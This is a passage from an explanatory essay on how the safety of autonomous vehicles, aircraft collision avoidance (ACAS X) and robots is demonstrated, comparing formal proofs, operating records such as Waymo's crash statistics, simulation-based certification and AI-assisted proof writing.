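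*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* aims for *legal safety*, which means that the car never causes an accident as long as others obey the traffic rules. If the car had to allow for anything other drivers might do, it could hardly ever drive. When the verifier can't approve the next trajectory in time, the car follows a fallback plan to a safe stop. The Technical University of Munich, where the method was developed, reported that it prevented accidents in simulations of everyday traffic without making the car drive worse (TUM, 2020).

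The method places few demands on the planner, which may be a language model. *SanDRA* (2025) has a language model suggest driving decisions and uses reachable sets to reject those that could be unsafe. The sets cover only legal behaviour by other vehicles and allow for measurement error.

Road users often break the rules. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* reports on a Chinese competition between 20 self-driving systems from leading research institutions. Its monitor detected that more than half failed to yield properly to road users with priority, including emergency vehicles and pedestrians at marked crossings. A legally safe car that met one of these systems at a junction could be in a collision that its proof does not cover, and its passengers could be hurt even though the car didn't cause the accident.

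### Evidence from operation

No one has proved that a commercial robotaxi is safe in every run. The best evidence of its safety is its driving record. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November 2026 ("Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...").

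The 82% reduction in injuries was measured under many real conditions that a proof has to make assumptions about. The cars drove with dirty sensors, late decisions and rounding errors, among people who broke the law. If any of these had often caused injuries, those injuries would be in the record, even if no engineer had anticipated the problem. A reduction in injuries is also closer to what passengers and regulators care about than a theorem about distances.

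But the record covers only the roads, weather and software of those miles. In the same article, Fortune reported that several Waymo cars entered a freeway construction closure, and that one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. On November 11, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit, so these incidents would not count against it in the injury statistics.

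Rare disasters are even harder to measure. By Koopman and Wagner's method, 270 million miles without a critical crash would give only about 87% confidence that the cars were as safe as New York's taxis, and the miles must be counted again from zero after each software update.

A proof can cover a new version of a self-driving car before it has driven a mile, and it covers rare events as fully as common ones. The specification "the car never enters a closed road" is easy to write, but to prove it, an engineer would have to assume that the car recognises every closure. If the car does enter a closed road, that assumption may well be what failed.

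Aviation has a much longer record. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that jet airliners now have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours. The risk has fallen by a factor of nearly 100 since 1970, although jets fly eight times as many hours. TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS X, contributed to this improvement, as did better radar, radio and training. Operating statistics measure the safety of the whole system but don't show how much each part contributes.

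### What regulators accept as evidence

The evidence for ACAS X came mostly from simulation and flight tests. Katz and colleagues describe how its developers used nine months of radar recordings to model how aircraft behave near one another, and then simulated large numbers of encounters. The main safety measure was the *risk ratio*, the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. A ratio of 0.1 would mean that the system prevents 90% of near collisions but still allows the rest, so a limit on the ratio is a requirement on the average over encounters.

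Pilots then flew 279 scripted encounters, mainly to check that the simulations were realistic. Airline pilots used ACAS X for nine months, which showed that some alerts needed changing. Regulators, manufacturers, pilots and air traffic controllers finally agreed on a standard that includes the decision logic as computer code. Formal verification found faults during development, but it was only one of many kinds of evidence. The Air Current reports that, after the January 2025 collision near Washington, D.C., US accident investigators recommended making ACAS X compulsory.

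ACAS X is also an easier case than a learned robot policy because its table is fixed and its inputs are a few physical quantities. Rules for machinery avoid the difficulty by focusing on the equipment that protects people. ISO 13855 covers where to place safeguards, and ISO/TS 15066 limits how much force a robot working alongside people may exert on them. An engineer can meet such requirements with a conventional safety system, whatever policy controls the robot the rest of the time.

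Safety is harder to demonstrate when the learned component is itself the safeguard. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, requires an outside body to assess safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. It does not require a formal proof, but a manufacturer can use one to support the assessment, along with tests of the proof's assumptions.

### Proofs written by AI

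If proofs took less work, more manufacturers might offer them. People had to find the invariants for Mitsch and colleagues' ground robots, but by 2026 language models could do some of that work, as in LLM2Cert, which uses them to find barrier functions. AI has also made verifiers easier to build. Vibecheck's developers, for example, wrote it with Claude Code.

*Refactoring-as-Propositions* describes how to carry a proof over when a design changes, by proving only how the new model relates to the old one. One of its examples replaces the safety condition in the ACAS X theorem with an equivalent formula that is easier to compute, without repeating the whole proof.

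These advances reduce the work of proving a theorem, but much of the work of verifying a robot lies in dealing with its surroundings. In the racing-car study, the verifier spent only about 10% of its running time analysing the neural network and most of the rest on the car's surroundings, especially on working out which wall each laser ray would hit. More computing would not have revealed the reflective surfaces, which the researchers discovered by driving the car down the corridor.
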